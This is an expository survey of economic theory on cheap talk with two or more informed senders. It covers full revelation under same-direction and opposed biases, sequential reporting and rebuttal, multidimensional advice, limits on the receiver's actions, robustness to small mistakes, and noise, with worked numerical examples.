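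Advice can be useful even when the senders' interests are opposed. Suppose a product contains a component made by either firm A or firm B, and the buyer wants the product only if the component is A's. Each firm knows who made the component and wants a sale only if it made the component itself. The firms want opposite actions in every state, yet full revelation is possible. If their reports agree, the buyer acts on them. If each firm names itself, she buys, and if each names the other, she declines. Firm B can't gain by lying: if the component is A's and B names itself, she still buys, and if the component is B's and B names A, she still declines. Firm A has no reason to lie, since it already gets the action it wants in both states. The promoter and the rival are useless because each wants the same action in every state.

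The result also requires that the receiver have only two actions. With three, the same reasoning determines the senders' expected payoffs but not the action. Both senders may value a middle action as much as a coin toss between the two extremes, and the receiver may prefer the middle action in one state and the extremes in another.

Commitment also matters. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), senders with exactly opposed interests commit to experiments that will inform the receiver, and they cannot misreport the results. Competition between them then unambiguously benefits a single receiver.

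### Two senders on a line

Most work on two senders uses Crawford and Sobel's setting with a one-dimensional state and quadratic losses, and gives each sender their own bias. In this setting, the senders' preferences depend on the state, and the direction of their biases matters a great deal.

If both senders want a higher action than the receiver, she can act on the lower of their two reports. Suppose both report the true state $\theta$. A sender who reports less pulls the action down, away from what he wants. A sender who reports more changes nothing, because she acts on the other report. So both tell the truth, however large their biases are. Two senders can therefore reveal the state fully even when each has a bias of 1/4 or more, at which a single sender would convey nothing. Believing the worse of two reports about a product is the same rule, since the receiver again acts on the report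 that is less favourable to both senders. Ambrus and Takahashi show that the rule works for biases in the same direction whatever the set of possible states.

If the senders' biases are opposed, neither report is less favourable to both of them. Suppose a leader sets military spending on the advice of a hawk, who wants $b > 0$ more than the leader does, and a dove, who wants $c > 0$ less. The hawk reports $h$ and the dove reports $d$.

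Suppose $d$ is the truth and the hawk lied. If he had been honest, the leader would have chosen $d$. The hawk's ideal action is $d+b$, so he gains from any action strictly between $d$ and $d+2b$. If instead $h$ is the truth and the dove lied, the dove gains from any action strictly between $h-2c$ and $h$. The leader's response must fall outside both intervals.

If the hawk gives the lower report, the leader can choose any action between the two reports, because it lies outside both senders' intervals. The problem is harder when each sender exaggerates in the expected direction, so that $h>d$. Suppose $b=c=0.2$, the hawk reports 0.6 and the dove reports 0.5. The hawk's interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and the dove's from 0.2 to 0.6, so a compromise of 0.55 would reward whichever of them lied. To avoid rewarding either, the leader has to choose an action of at least 0.9 or at most 0.2. She can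 justify this only if she believes the state is far from both reports. Battaglini objected to such beliefs, which matter for whether these equilibria survive small mistakes.

Sometimes not even an extreme action is available. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) worked out when this happens if the states lie on a line, and Ambrus and Takahashi extended the result to any set of states. Full revelation fails exactly when, for some pair of reports, every available action would reward one of the two possible liars. Here only actions between 0 and 1 are available, since no belief could justify any other.

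With opposing biases on $[0,1]$, the condition reduces to one inequality. The action 0 can tempt only the dove, and it does so when $h<2c$. The action 1 can tempt only the hawk, and it does so when $d>1-2b$. If either fails, the leader can respond with that extreme action. If both hold and $d<h$, the two intervals overlap and cover everything from 0 to 1, so she has no safe response. Reports that satisfy

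$$1-2b<d<h<2c$$

exist if and only if $1-2b<2c$. Full revelation is therefore possible exactly when

$$b+c\le\tfrac12 .$$

A hawk and a dove with biases of 1/4 each just meet this condition, although either alone would convey nothing. With biases of 0.3, they fail to meet it. For example, if the hawk reports 0.55 and the dove reports 0.45, the hawk's interval runs from 0.45 to past 1 and the dove's from below 0 to 0.55, so the two intervals together cover every available action.

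This condition depends on the length of the interval of states, but not on the prior. A longer interval gives the receiver more room to punish conflicting reports. For an interval of any length, Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is possible if the sizes of the biases sum to at most half that length. If the state can be any real number, full revelation is possible whatever the biases. They also prove that when full revelation is impossible, there are two ranges of states such that, in every equilibrium, the receiver's action misses her ideal by more than some fixed amount throughout at least one of them.

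The example of the hawk and the dove comes from political science, where Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel (1989) studied a legislature that takes advice from two committees with equal and opposite biases. Krishna and Morgan point out that in the equilibrium Gilligan and Krehbiel constructed for simultaneous reports, both committees babble if their biases are between 1/4 and 1/2. Krishna (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, finds that a legislature advised by committees with different interests can achieve full efficiency if it may choose any policy it likes. Under a closed rule, which lets it choose only between a proposal and the status quo, some inefficiency always remains.

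### When a second expert hears the first

So far neither sender has known what the other said. Suppose now that the two sellers speak in turn and in public. The product is middling, but the first seller calls it good. If the second says "middling", the buyer declines. If he also says "good", she believes them both and buys. He wants the sale as much as the first seller does, so he says "good". Full revelation is no longer possible, and the buyer gets only the 1/3 that she could get from one seller.

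Krishna and Morgan study this order of play on the line and prove that if each expert speaks once, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is fully revealing, whichever way the experts are biased. When both are biased in the same direction, the reason is the same as with the sellers. If the receiver acts on the lower report, the first expert can exaggerate slightly, and the second prefers to exaggerate too.

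The second expert could deter the exaggeration by planning to report the truth whatever he hears. Bayesian equilibrium allows this plan because he never has to carry it out. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out because he would abandon it as soon as he heard an exaggeration that suited him.

When both experts are biased in the same direction, the receiver should consult only the less biased one. Krishna and Morgan illustrate this with an example in which the first expert to speak has a bias of 1/40 and the second has a bias of 1/9. In one equilibrium, the receiver learns which of four intervals, divided at 1/180, 22/180 and 61/180, contains the state.

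In units of 1/360, the boundaries are 2, 44 and 122, the four actions are 1, 23, 83 and 241, and the biases are 9 and 40. At 44, the mild expert's ideal is 53, halfway between the actions 23 and 83, so he is indifferent between them. At 122, the strongly biased expert's ideal is 162, halfway between 83 and 241. These two boundaries follow the same rule as with a single expert, who is indifferent at each boundary between the actions on either side.

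At the boundary at 2, the mild expert's ideal is 11, which is closer to action 1 than to 23, so a little above 2 he would still prefer the receiver to take action 1. But if he suggested it, the strongly biased expert would contradict him, because that expert's ideal at 2 is 42, halfway between 1 and 83, and above 2 he prefers 83. The receiver would then take action 83, which the mild expert likes less than 23. So the mild expert doesn't suggest action 1, although he would if he were the only expert.

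Yet the receiver is worse off, with an expected loss of 0.0250, three times the 0.0083 she gets by consulting the mild expert alone. Nearly all of the loss comes from the top interval, which would start at 0.6 if the mild expert advised alone. With both experts, the strongly biased one sets that cutoff at 0.34, so the receiver cannot distinguish between any states above 0.34.

| Advice from | Boundaries | Receiver's expected loss |
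|---|---|---|
| Mild expert alone | 1/10, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0083 |
| Strongly biased expert alone | 5/18 | 0.0332 |
| Both in turn, equilibrium above | 1/180, 22/180, 61/180 | 0.0250 |
| Both in turn, best equilibrium with three boundaries that uses both | 1/72, 23/180, 41/120 | 0.0247 |
| Both, if neither knew of the other | 1/10, 5/18, 3/10, 6/10 | 0.0081 |

If each expert thought he was the receiver's only adviser, she could combine their reports and do slightly better than with the mild expert alone. Once the experts know about each other, this is not an equilibrium, because when the state is near 1/10 the mild expert would want to send a message that leads to a higher action.

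In their general argument, Krishna and Morgan start with any boundary at which the mild expert is not indifferent and move it right until he is. The other boundaries then move right too, which makes the intervals more even and lowers the receiver's loss. Repeating this step leads to the equilibrium in which the receiver listens only to the mild expert. Even the strongly biased expert would agree to this before learning the state, because he then ranks equilibria as the receiver does.

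The argument covers equilibria in which the action never falls as the state rises. Other equilibria can exist, though Krishna and Morgan give conditions that rule them out. The result also depends on the order of play, since two experts with these same biases can fully reveal the state if they report at the same time. A receiver with like-biased advisers therefore has good reason to keep each from hearing the other's report.

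### Opposed experts and rebuttal

An expert with an opposing bias does help, even if he speaks second, because he does not want to support the other's exaggerations. Suppose again that the biases are 0.2 in each direction, and that the dove speaks first. The leader follows the dove unless the hawk names an action at least 0.4 higher, in which case she follows the hawk.

Suppose the state is 0.5 and the dove says so. The hawk's ideal is 0.7. He can accept 0.5 or overrule the dove and get 0.9, which is just as far from his ideal, so he has no reason to overrule. If the dove says 0.4 instead, the hawk can get 0.8, which he prefers to 0.4, so he overrules the dove. The dove then gets 0.8 instead of the 0.5 he would have gotten by telling the truth.

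This works only for states below 0.6. Above that, the hawk would have to name an action above 1 to punish the dove, and the leader would not take such an action whatever she believed. She therefore learns only that the state is above 0.6 and takes action 0.8. Her expected loss is $0.4^3/12=0.0053$, compared with 0.0608 if she consults either expert alone. With biases of 0.3, the same construction reveals every state below 0.4, even though simultaneous reports could no longer reveal every state and either expert alone would reveal nothing.

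The distance of 0.4 is twice the hawk's bias, so the leader has to know that bias well. If she is unsure of it, she would do better to set the distance slightly too high than slightly too low. If she requires 0.41, the dove can understate the state by up to 0.005 before the hawk objects, which does her little harm. If she requires only 0.39, the hawk overrules even a truthful dove, and she ends up with 0.89 when the state is 0.5.

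Krishna and Morgan call an expert an extremist if, in every state, he prefers the most extreme action in his direction to the receiver's ideal action. On this line, an extremist has a bias of at least 1/2. Two extremists convey no information, whether the receiver consults them separately or together. An extremist who speaks last is also of no use, because he would overrule the other expert whatever the state.

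The states above 0.6 remain hidden because the leader cannot go high enough to punish the dove. She could punish a hawk who exaggerates there by going lower, but only if the dove can reply to him. In the published version of their paper, Krishna and Morgan (2001) show that full revelation is possible with opposing biases if the experts can rebut each other. The following debate achieves it with biases of 0.2.

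1. The dove either names a state below 0.5 or says "high".
2. If he named a state, the hawk can accept it or overrule him with an action at least 0.4 higher, as before.
3. If he said "high", the hawk names a number. If it is below 0.5, the leader takes that action and the debate ends.
4. If it is 0.5 or more, the dove can accept it or rebut the hawk with an action at least 0.4 lower.

In state 0.7, the dove says "high" and the hawk says 0.7. The dove's ideal is 0.5, and a rebuttal could get him 0.3 at best, which is as far from 0.5 as 0.7 is. So he accepts the hawk's report. If the hawk says 0.8 instead, the dove can rebut with 0.4, and the hawk would have done better by telling the truth.

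The dove has no reason to lie at the start either. If he names 0.45 in state 0.7, the hawk overrules him with 0.9. If he says "high" in state 0.3, hoping to get a lower action by rebutting the hawk later, the hawk names an action just below 0.5 and ends the debate. Both lies lead to a higher action than the truth would have.

The leader therefore learns every state. The dividing line between the two halves of the debate must be at least $2c$, so that she can choose an action low enough to punish the hawk, and at most $1-2b$, so that she can choose one high enough to punish the dove. Such a line exists exactly when $b+c\le\frac12$, so this debate can reveal every state for the same biases as simultaneous reports can. But in the debate, she never has to respond to a conflict with an action that neither expert named.

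## Advice on several issues at once

When a decision covers several issues rather than one, a sender's interests may conflict with the receiver's on one issue and match hers on another. Battaglini used this to construct an equilibrium in which two senders fully reveal the state, however large their biases are.

Let the state be $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and the action $a=(a_1,a_2)$, with one number for each issue. The receiver wants $a=\theta$. Sender 1 wants $\beta$ more than she does on issue 1 but agrees with her about issue 2. Sender 2 wants $\gamma$ more on issue 2 but agrees with her about issue 1. Their losses are

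$$(a_1-\theta_1-\beta)^2+(a_2-\theta_2)^2\quad\text{and}\quad(a_1-\theta_1)^2+(a_2-\theta_2-\gamma)^2 .$$

The receiver asks each sender about the issue on which he is unbiased. She sets $a_2$ equal to sender 1's report and $a_1$ equal to sender 2's. Because $a_1$ depends only on sender 2's report, sender 1 can affect only the term $(a_2-\theta_2)^2$ in his loss, so he reports $\theta_2$ truthfully. Sender 2 reports $\theta_1$ truthfully for the same reason. The size of the biases does not matter, because neither sender can affect the action on the issue on which he is biased.

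A lone lie costs nothing under the majority rule, but here each report settles one issue by itself, so a lie always costs the liar something, even if he expects the other sender to lie. The reports can't contradict each other either, since they are about different issues. (How much people reveal in practice is a question for laboratory experiments such as one by Vespa and Wilson (2016).)

Battaglini's motivating example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. The car industry and the environmentalists both knew more than the House about the law's likely effects, and each had a strong bias on one dimension. According to an account that Battaglini quotes, supporters of tighter rules spoke almost entirely about health and the environment, while opponents spoke almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs. If each lobby was biased on the subject it spoke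 about most, then under the construction the House would ask the car makers about health and the environmentalists about jobs.

### Biases in any two directions

Biases rarely line up so neatly with the issues. In general, sender $i$'s ideal action is $\theta+b_i$, where the vector $b_i$ is his bias, and his loss is $|a-\theta-b_i|^2$, the squared distance between the action $a$ and his ideal. Let $n_i$ be a direction at right angles to $b_i$. If the action is a distance $t$ from $\theta$ in this direction, his loss is $t^2+|b_i|^2$ by Pythagoras' theorem. So if he can move the action only along this line, he wants it to be $\theta$, the receiver's ideal.

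With two issues, the receiver can write any state as

$$\theta=c_1n_1+c_2n_2,$$

provided that $n_1$ and $n_2$ are not parallel. She asks sender 1 for $c_1$ and sender 2 for $c_2$, and takes the action that their answers describe. When sender 2 is truthful, sender 1 can move the action away from $\theta$ only along $n_1$, so he tells the truth, and the same holds with the roles swapped.

For example, suppose sender 1 wants more spending on issue 1 than the receiver does, while sender 2 wants more on both issues equally. Sender 2 then disagrees with the receiver about the total, but not about how to divide a given total. The receiver asks sender 1 for the total and sender 2 for $\theta_1$. In state $(3,5)$, they answer 8 and 3. Each sender can change only something he and the receiver agree on, which is $a_2$ (spending on issue 2) for sender 1 and the division of the total for sender 2.

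Adding more issues causes no difficulty, because both senders agree with the receiver about any change at right angles to both biases. With ten issues, for example, their disagreements with her all lie in a plane, and she can ask either sender about the other eight dimensions.

The construction fails if the biases are parallel, because both senders then disagree with the receiver about the same thing and she has no one else to ask about it. If the biases point in the same direction, she can still learn the state by acting on the report that is less favourable to both senders. If they point in opposite directions, her problem is the same as with the hawk and the dove. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, note that full revelation is impossible in this case if she doesn't know how large the biases are and they may be arbitrarily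 large.

In theory, the biases can be almost parallel, but in practice this would make the receiver's action very sensitive to differences between what the senders know. For example, if the biases point in the directions $(1,0)$ and $(10,1)$, a discrepancy of 0.1 between the senders' estimates of $\theta_1$ moves $a_2$ by 1.

The order of play matters too, unless the biases are at right angles. In the example with the total, suppose sender 1 has a bias of 2 and speaks first and in public. He can then overstate the total by 2. Sender 2 divides the extra evenly because he wants more of both, so each issue gets 1 more than the receiver wants. This lowers sender 1's loss from 4 to 2. When the biases are at right angles, sender 2 has no reason to adjust his report to a lie by sender 1, and Battaglini shows that the construction still works.

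The losses need not be quadratic. According to Battaglini, the shape of the senders' indifference curves at the receiver's ideal action matters, not how close their own ideals are to hers. This goes against what Keith Krehbiel called the outlier principle, that a legislative committee is less informative the more extreme its preferences are. Some empirical work had found that many committees of the US Congress are more extreme than Congress as a whole. Battaglini argues that this doesn't show that they are useless sources of information, as long as they are extreme in different directions.

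### Why one sender is not enough

Since sender 1 is honest about issue 2, the receiver can learn about that issue from him alone if the two issues are unrelated. But Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, stress that information about one issue is often also information about others.

Suppose that both issues have mean 0 and that, given $\theta_2$, the receiver expects $\theta_1$ to be $\theta_2/2$. If she believes sender 1's report $m$ on issue 2, she takes the action $(m/2,\,m)$. If sender 1 has a bias of 10 on issue 1, then in state $(0,0)$ he would report 4 instead of 0, because the resulting action $(2,4)$ lowers his loss from 100 to 80.

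A second sender removes this temptation. Once sender 2 has revealed $\theta_1$, the receiver can learn nothing more about it from sender 1's report on issue 2. Levy and Razin give this explanation in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* and add that it depends on both senders knowing exactly the same thing. If sender 2 knew $\theta_1$ only roughly, sender 1's report on issue 2 would again affect the receiver's estimate of $\theta_1$.

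A single sender can sometimes make credible comparisons, though. Suppose the two issues are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and the sender wants the action on each to be 10 higher than the receiver does. He says which issue is larger, and the receiver takes the action $(2/3,1/3)$ or $(1/3,2/3)$. Both actions have the same total, so he has no reason to lie, and her expected loss falls from 1/6 to 1/9. But if his bias were 10 on issue 1 and 11 on issue 2, he would always say issue 2 is larger.

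Levy and Razin argue that, when the conflict is large enough, one sender can convey information only under such knife-edge assumptions. Ambrus and Takahashi point to a construction by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh that survives small asymmetries. These findings are compatible because a given ratio between the biases makes the message less informative when both biases are larger. With biases of 1 and 1.1 in the example, the sender would still name issue 1 whenever it was ahead by more than 0.1, so his message would remain informative.

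Lipnowski and Ravid (2026), in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues*, study a sender who wants the same action as the receiver but cares about different errors. The receiver can respond only on a few issues. They find that the issues discussed must be statistically unrelated to the issues left out, and separable from them in the sender's preferences. For instance, a manager who cares only about the total budget for two products can credibly report that total. If the owner used the report to set only the first product's budget, the manager would inflate it whenever the second product needed more.

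### When the receiver's actions are limited

Battaglini assumes that the receiver can take any action, but Ambrus and Takahashi give an example in which she can't. A policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education than she does, and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. If their losses depend on the amounts for education and the military, and healthcare gets the remainder, this is the two-issue case from the start of the section. She should ask the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military. But the two reports together may imply spending more than the whole budget on education and the military, which is impossible because healthcare can't get less than nothing.

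Suppose the best budget is 60% for education, 30% for the military and 10% for healthcare. The left-wing analyst truthfully reports 30% for the military. If the right-wing analyst reports 80% for education, the two shares add up to 110%, which is impossible, so the outcome depends on how the policymaker responds. If she responds to impossible reports by splitting the money evenly between education and the military, a right-wing analyst who wants 20 points more for the military than she does has a reason to overstate the education share. He gets the 50% he wants for the military and misses his ideal on education by only 10 points.

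The policymaker can prevent this by giving everything to healthcare whenever the reports exceed the budget. Neither analyst can gain from that, because it takes money away from the item he favours. Full revelation is therefore still possible in this example, but she again has to respond to reports that cannot both be true, which the original construction avoided.

The outcome is different if the left-wing analyst wants to cut the military budget and the right-wing analyst wants to cut education, with the savings going to healthcare. An all-healthcare budget may now reward a liar. The left-wing analyst's worst budget is all military and the right-wing analyst's is all education, so no budget is worst for both. If their biases are equally large, full revelation is possible only when each bias is at most half the budget. Suppose the biases are 60 points, and the left-wing analyst reports 55%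 for education and 45% for the military while the right-wing analyst reports the reverse. Any budget would then reward one of the analysts if that analyst had lied.

This follows from the same condition as for the hawk and the dove, with circles in place of intervals: full revelation fails if the circles of the two possible liars can together cover every available action. Each circle is centred on a sender's ideal point, has radius $|b_i|$ and contains the actions he prefers to the truth. (With three or more issues, the circles become balls.)

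Ambrus and Takahashi derive two results from this for closed and bounded sets of states. One is that full revelation is possible, as on an interval, if the lengths of the biases add up to at most half the distance between the two states farthest apart, because two such circles are too small to cover the line between those states.

When the directions of the two senders' biases are fixed, full revelation is possible however large the biases are if and only if some point of the set is worst for both senders, meaning that no other point lies further against either bias. The receiver can then choose that point whenever the senders' reports conflict. Such a point is necessary because, as a bias grows, the edge of the circle near the truth approaches a straight line at right angles to the bias, so the sender cares almost only about how far the action moves in the direction of his bias. Unless the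 two biases have the same direction, a point that is worst for both senders must be a corner.

| Available actions | Biases | Is full revelation possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plane | Any | Yes |
| Disc of radius 1 | Different directions | Only if neither is longer than 1 |
| Square with sides of 1 | The senders do not pull in opposite directions on either issue | Yes |
| Square with sides of 1 | They pull in opposite directions on some issue | Not if one sender's bias exceeds 1/2 on both issues |
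| Budget triangle | One analyst wants more for education, the other more for the military | Yes |
| Budget triangle | One wants less for education, the other less for the military, by equal amounts | Only if each bias is at most half the budget |

On the disc, one large bias is enough to prevent full revelation, however small the other is. The square corresponds to separate limits on each issue, so if each sender is biased on only one of the two issues, any pair of answers is feasible and Battaglini's construction works unchanged. In the budget example, the construction fails because the limit applies to the two issues jointly.

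Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that whether the set of possible states is bounded matters more than the number of issues. Two senders can also reveal everything on an unbounded line, whatever their biases, but they cannot do so on a disc if their biases are large and point in different directions. More rounds of talk do not restore full revelation when the biases are large enough.

Having several issues still helps, because two biases that differ in direction need not be exactly opposed, as they must be on a line. Ambrus and Takahashi show that, under mild conditions on the prior, two senders whose biases are not exactly opposite can convey some information however large those biases are. Their equilibrium uses a direction in which both senders want more, and the receiver acts on the message that is less favourable to both.

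### When the receiver does not know which way the senders lean

In Battaglini's model, the receiver need not know how large the biases are, but she must know their directions, because she chooses her questions to fit them. If she has a direction wrong, the size of the bias matters too. Suppose she thinks that sender 1 is biased only on issue 1, but his bias is really $(10,1)$. When she asks him about issue 2, he reports $\theta_2+1$. If his bias were $(100,10)$, he would report $\theta_2+10$.

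The receiver may be unable to find a question that sender 1 would answer honestly whichever bias he has. With two issues, only one line is at right angles to a given bias. If his bias may point in either of two directions that are not parallel, no line is at right angles to both. Whatever line she lets him move the action along, at least one of the two biases would make him want to exaggerate. Asking him which bias he has does not help, because he would give the answer that suited him.

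With more issues, the construction can still work under some uncertainty about the senders' biases. If sender 1 may be biased in any way on issues 1 and 2, and sender 2 in any way on issues 3 and 4, sender 1 will still be honest about issues 3 and 4, and sender 2 about issues 1 and 2.

Even where the construction fails, full revelation may be possible by other means. Meyer and colleagues show that, with two issues, if full revelation is possible with the two least aligned biases the senders might have, it is possible without knowing which biases they actually have. In the budget example, the policymaker can ask both analysts for the whole budget. An analyst who wants more for education, more for the military or any mixture of the two never prefers an all-healthcare budget to the truth, so the policymaker can use that budget to deter lies without knowing which analyst wants what. Meyer and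 colleagues also construct a milder response, which takes the lower of the two reported figures for each item.

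## Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Giving the whole budget to healthcare whenever the analysts' reports differ deters both from lying, but it is a drastic response to a difference of one percentage point. Two honest analysts who read the same data slightly differently would trigger it.

Small mistakes also undermine the equilibrium with the hawk and the dove. Suppose each has a bias of 0.2 and the state is 0.5, but the hawk misreads it as 0.51. Each reports what he saw. To deter lies, the leader has to respond to these reports with an action of at least 0.9 or at most 0.11, although an action near 0.5 would suit her far better. If she suspects an honest mistake, she won't choose such an extreme action, and without that threat the experts would exaggerate. This is why Battaglini objected to the beliefs behind such equilibria.

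### Small disagreements, small responses

Ambrus and Takahashi turn the objection into a test. Write $y(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ for the receiver's action when sender 1 has observed $\theta_1$, sender 2 has observed $\theta_2$ and both follow their equilibrium strategies. The equilibrium is continuous on the diagonal if, for every state $\theta$,

$$y(\theta_1,\theta_2)\to y(\theta,\theta)\quad\text{as }\theta_1\to\theta\text{ and }\theta_2\to\theta.$$

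Reports that nearly agree must lead to nearly the same action as reports that agree exactly. The test assumes that the mistakes are small and that all the players believe both senders see the state exactly. Continuity ensures that the receiver loses little if this belief is slightly wrong.

When both senders want a higher action than the receiver does, the equilibrium in which the receiver acts on the lower of their two reports survives small mistakes. Battaglini's construction for several issues also survives them if every action is available. But no fully revealing equilibrium does when there is a single issue and the senders are a hawk, who wants a higher action than the receiver, and a dove, who wants a lower one. If the hawk's report is slightly above the dove's, every action near the two reports would reward one of them for lying.

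When there are two issues, limits on the receiver's actions cause the same failure. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the available actions form a bounded two-dimensional set with a smooth edge, such as a disc, no fully revealing equilibrium is continuous on the diagonal unless the biases point in the same direction. This holds however small the biases are, although full revelation itself is possible when they are small.

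Suppose the disc has radius 1, sender 1 wants 0.1 more on issue 1, and sender 2 wants 0.1 more on issue 2. Suppose also that both reports are on the edge of the disc, near the point where the total of the two issues is lowest, and that sender 1's report has slightly more of issue 1 and slightly less of issue 2 than sender 2's. A safe response close to both reports would need to have no more of issue 1 than sender 2 reported and no more of issue 2 than sender 1 reported. Such an action lies just outside the disc, and the nearest safe action inside the disc is about 0.14 from the reports, however close together they are.

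Partial revelation is easier to protect. The equilibrium that conveys some information whenever the biases are not exactly opposite is continuous on the diagonal.

### When the biases may be of any size

Meyer and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model the receiver knows only a range of possible directions for each bias, and the biases may be arbitrarily large. The set of available actions is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. They prove that whenever full revelation is possible in this setting, it is also possible with small punishments for small disagreements. (With three or more issues, the proof requires the range of directions to have finitely many extremes.)

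A response is sure to deter a sender with a very large bias only if it does not move the action in the direction of his bias. When the biases are small and known, the receiver can also deter lies by overshooting, as the leader does when she responds to the hawk with 0.9. Overshooting does not work against a bias of unknown size, so an effective punishment must not move the action in the direction of the sender's bias. If a distant punishment meets this condition, a small step toward it usually does too, and convexity ensures that the receiver can take that step.

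In the budget example, suppose one analyst reports 60% for education and 30% for the military, and the other reports 61% and 29%. The policymaker can choose 60% and 29%, which leaves 11% for healthcare. Neither analyst can gain by lying, because if the other is honest, a false report can only lower the two shares.

This is an example of what Meyer and colleagues call the min rule. For two issues and biases in the directions $b_1$ and $b_2$, the receiver responds to the reports $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ with the action $y$ that satisfies

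$$b_1\cdot y=\min(b_1\cdot\theta',\,b_1\cdot\theta''),\qquad b_2\cdot y=\min(b_2\cdot\theta',\,b_2\cdot\theta'').$$

Suppose again that sender 1 wants more on issue 1 and sender 2 wants more on both issues equally. If the reports are $(3,5)$ and $(4,3)$, the receiver takes the lower figure for issue 1, which is 3, and the lower total, which is 7, so her action is $(3,4)$. If she is unsure of the directions of the biases, she applies the rule to the two least aligned directions they might have.

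With two issues, the min rule gives an available action whenever full revelation is possible. Unlike Battaglini's construction, it never exceeds the budget, because each sender's report is already within it and the rule only lowers the reported figures. Among responses that don't depend on who sent which report, it is also the mildest that deters both senders however large their biases are.

Meyer and colleagues find out whether full revelation is possible by looking at the edge of the set of available actions. At each smooth point of the edge, one direction $n$ points straight inward. With two issues and known directions, their local deterrence condition requires that $n$ never lie strictly between the two bias directions. Suppose it did at some point $\theta$, so that $n=\alpha b_1+\beta b_2$ with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive. Every available action $a$ satisfies $n\cdot(a-\theta)\ge0$,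 and therefore

$$\alpha\,b_1\cdot(a-\theta)+\beta\,b_2\cdot(a-\theta)\ge0 .$$

Unless $a=\theta$, at least one of the two terms is positive, so the action moves in the direction of at least one sender's bias. The receiver therefore cannot move away from $\theta$ in a way that is sure to punish both senders. The condition is also sufficient. If she can deter small lies at the edge, she can deter all lies.

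For example, suppose one sender wants more spending on issue 1 and the other wants more on issue 2. A cap on total spending does not prevent full revelation, because moving inward from the cap means spending less on both issues. A minimum for total spending makes full revelation impossible when the biases may be arbitrarily large, because moving inward then means spending more on both issues, a direction that lies between the two biases.

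The condition explains why the two results are consistent. On a disc, the inward directions cover the full circle, so one of them lies between any two different biases. Full revelation is therefore impossible if the biases may be arbitrarily large, and the theorem of Meyer and colleagues does not apply. The fully revealing equilibria on the disc require known, small biases and rely on overshooting. A bounded set can satisfy the condition only if it has a corner, such as the all-healthcare budget.

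An earlier version of the paper by Meyer and colleagues shows that, with two issues, small punishments suffice for biases of a known size if and only if full revelation is possible for biases of any size. Close to the truth, the edge of even a small circle is nearly straight, so only the direction of the bias matters there.

With three issues, uncertainty about the directions of the senders' biases can by itself leave the receiver without a safe response. Suppose the available actions fill the tetrahedron with corners $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and each sender may want more on any of the issues. If the reports are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, a response that is safe against every bias must be zero or less on all three issues, and no available action meets that condition. If the receiver knew that one sender wanted more only on issue 1 and the other only on issue 2, she could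 safely respond with $(0,0,1)$.

### Two kinds of noise

When the players know that the senders sometimes misread the state, conflicting reports occur in equilibrium. Bayes' rule then determines what the receiver believes after seeing them, and that belief depends on the kind of noise.

Under replacement noise, each sender usually sees the state exactly but occasionally sees a random value unrelated to it. Under continuous noise, each sender sees a random value close to the state, so two senders almost never see exactly the same value.

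Suppose there is replacement noise, and the hawk reports 0.6 while the dove reports 0.5. If both experts are honest and equally reliable and all values are equally likely, the leader should give each a 1/2 probability of being right and choose 0.55. But then a hawk with a bias of 0.2 who sees 0.5 would report 0.9, so that the leader averages it with the dove's 0.5 and chooses 0.7, the hawk's ideal. Battaglini showed that experts with large enough opposing biases cannot fully reveal the state under such noise, however long the line is.

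Ambrus and Lu found that two senders, a hawk and a dove, can come very close to fully revealing the state if the interval of possible states is long enough relative to their biases. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 can be divided into ten blocks of ten cells, each cell 0.01 long. If the state is in cell $k$ of block $l$, the hawk sends the number $k$ and the dove sends $k+l-1$, minus 10 if this exceeds 10. Each pair of numbers identifies exactly one cell.

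In state 0.234, which is in the fourth cell of the third block, the hawk sends 4 and the dove sends 6. The leader identifies the cell and chooses its midpoint, 0.235. If the hawk sends 3 instead, she chooses 0.325, and if he sends 5, she chooses 0.145. No change in one expert's message moves the action by less than 0.09, which is too far to benefit an expert whose bias is at most 0.04. (If the hawk simply named the first decimal and the dove the second, the dove could lower the action by 0.01.)

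With biases of 0.04, the leader's expected loss is about 0.000008, compared with 0.0132 if she consulted only the hawk. Since every pair of messages occurs in equilibrium, she never has to interpret an unexpected pair. If replacement errors are rare enough, a pair still almost certainly means what it meant without noise, so the equilibrium survives.

Many senders can achieve something similar when the state lies on a line of fixed length. Rubanov (2025), in *Asymptotic full revelation in cheap talk with many senders*, constructs an equilibrium that approaches full revelation exponentially fast as the number of senders grows. The equilibrium survives replacement noise and uses only two types of message, even if the biases are about as large as the whole range of states.

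Continuous noise is a much harder test for the hundred cells. At a state of 0.24, the correct messages change from 4 and 6 to 5 and 7. If the hawk sees 0.239 and the dove sees 0.241, they send 4 and 7, and the leader chooses 0.335. If the hawk sees 0.241 and the dove sees 0.239, they send 5 and 6, and the leader chooses 0.145.

The hawk prefers 0.335 to 0.145, so he keeps sending 4 when he sees a state slightly above 0.24. The dove prefers 0.145, so he keeps sending 6. Each then expects the other to switch later than planned, which gives him a reason to switch even later. The change can spread far from the original boundary.

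Ambrus and Lu offer two remedies. On an unbounded line, a mediator can collect the senders' observations and pass them to the receiver. If no single state could have produced both reports, the mediator instead sends a false pair built around a random number, drawn so that the senders' expected loss is infinite. Any lie risks this outcome, so both senders report honestly. Without a mediator, the senders can communicate in two rounds. Sender 1 first announces a division of the line in which every observation sender 2 might have made falls into one cell. This second method requires a long line and further restrictions on the noise.

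Even under replacement noise, experts seem unlikely to start using a hundred-cell code on their own. Ambrus and Lu recommend their construction mainly for a policymaker who can propose a system of communication but cannot commit to her decisions in advance.

### Noise whose exact form is unknown

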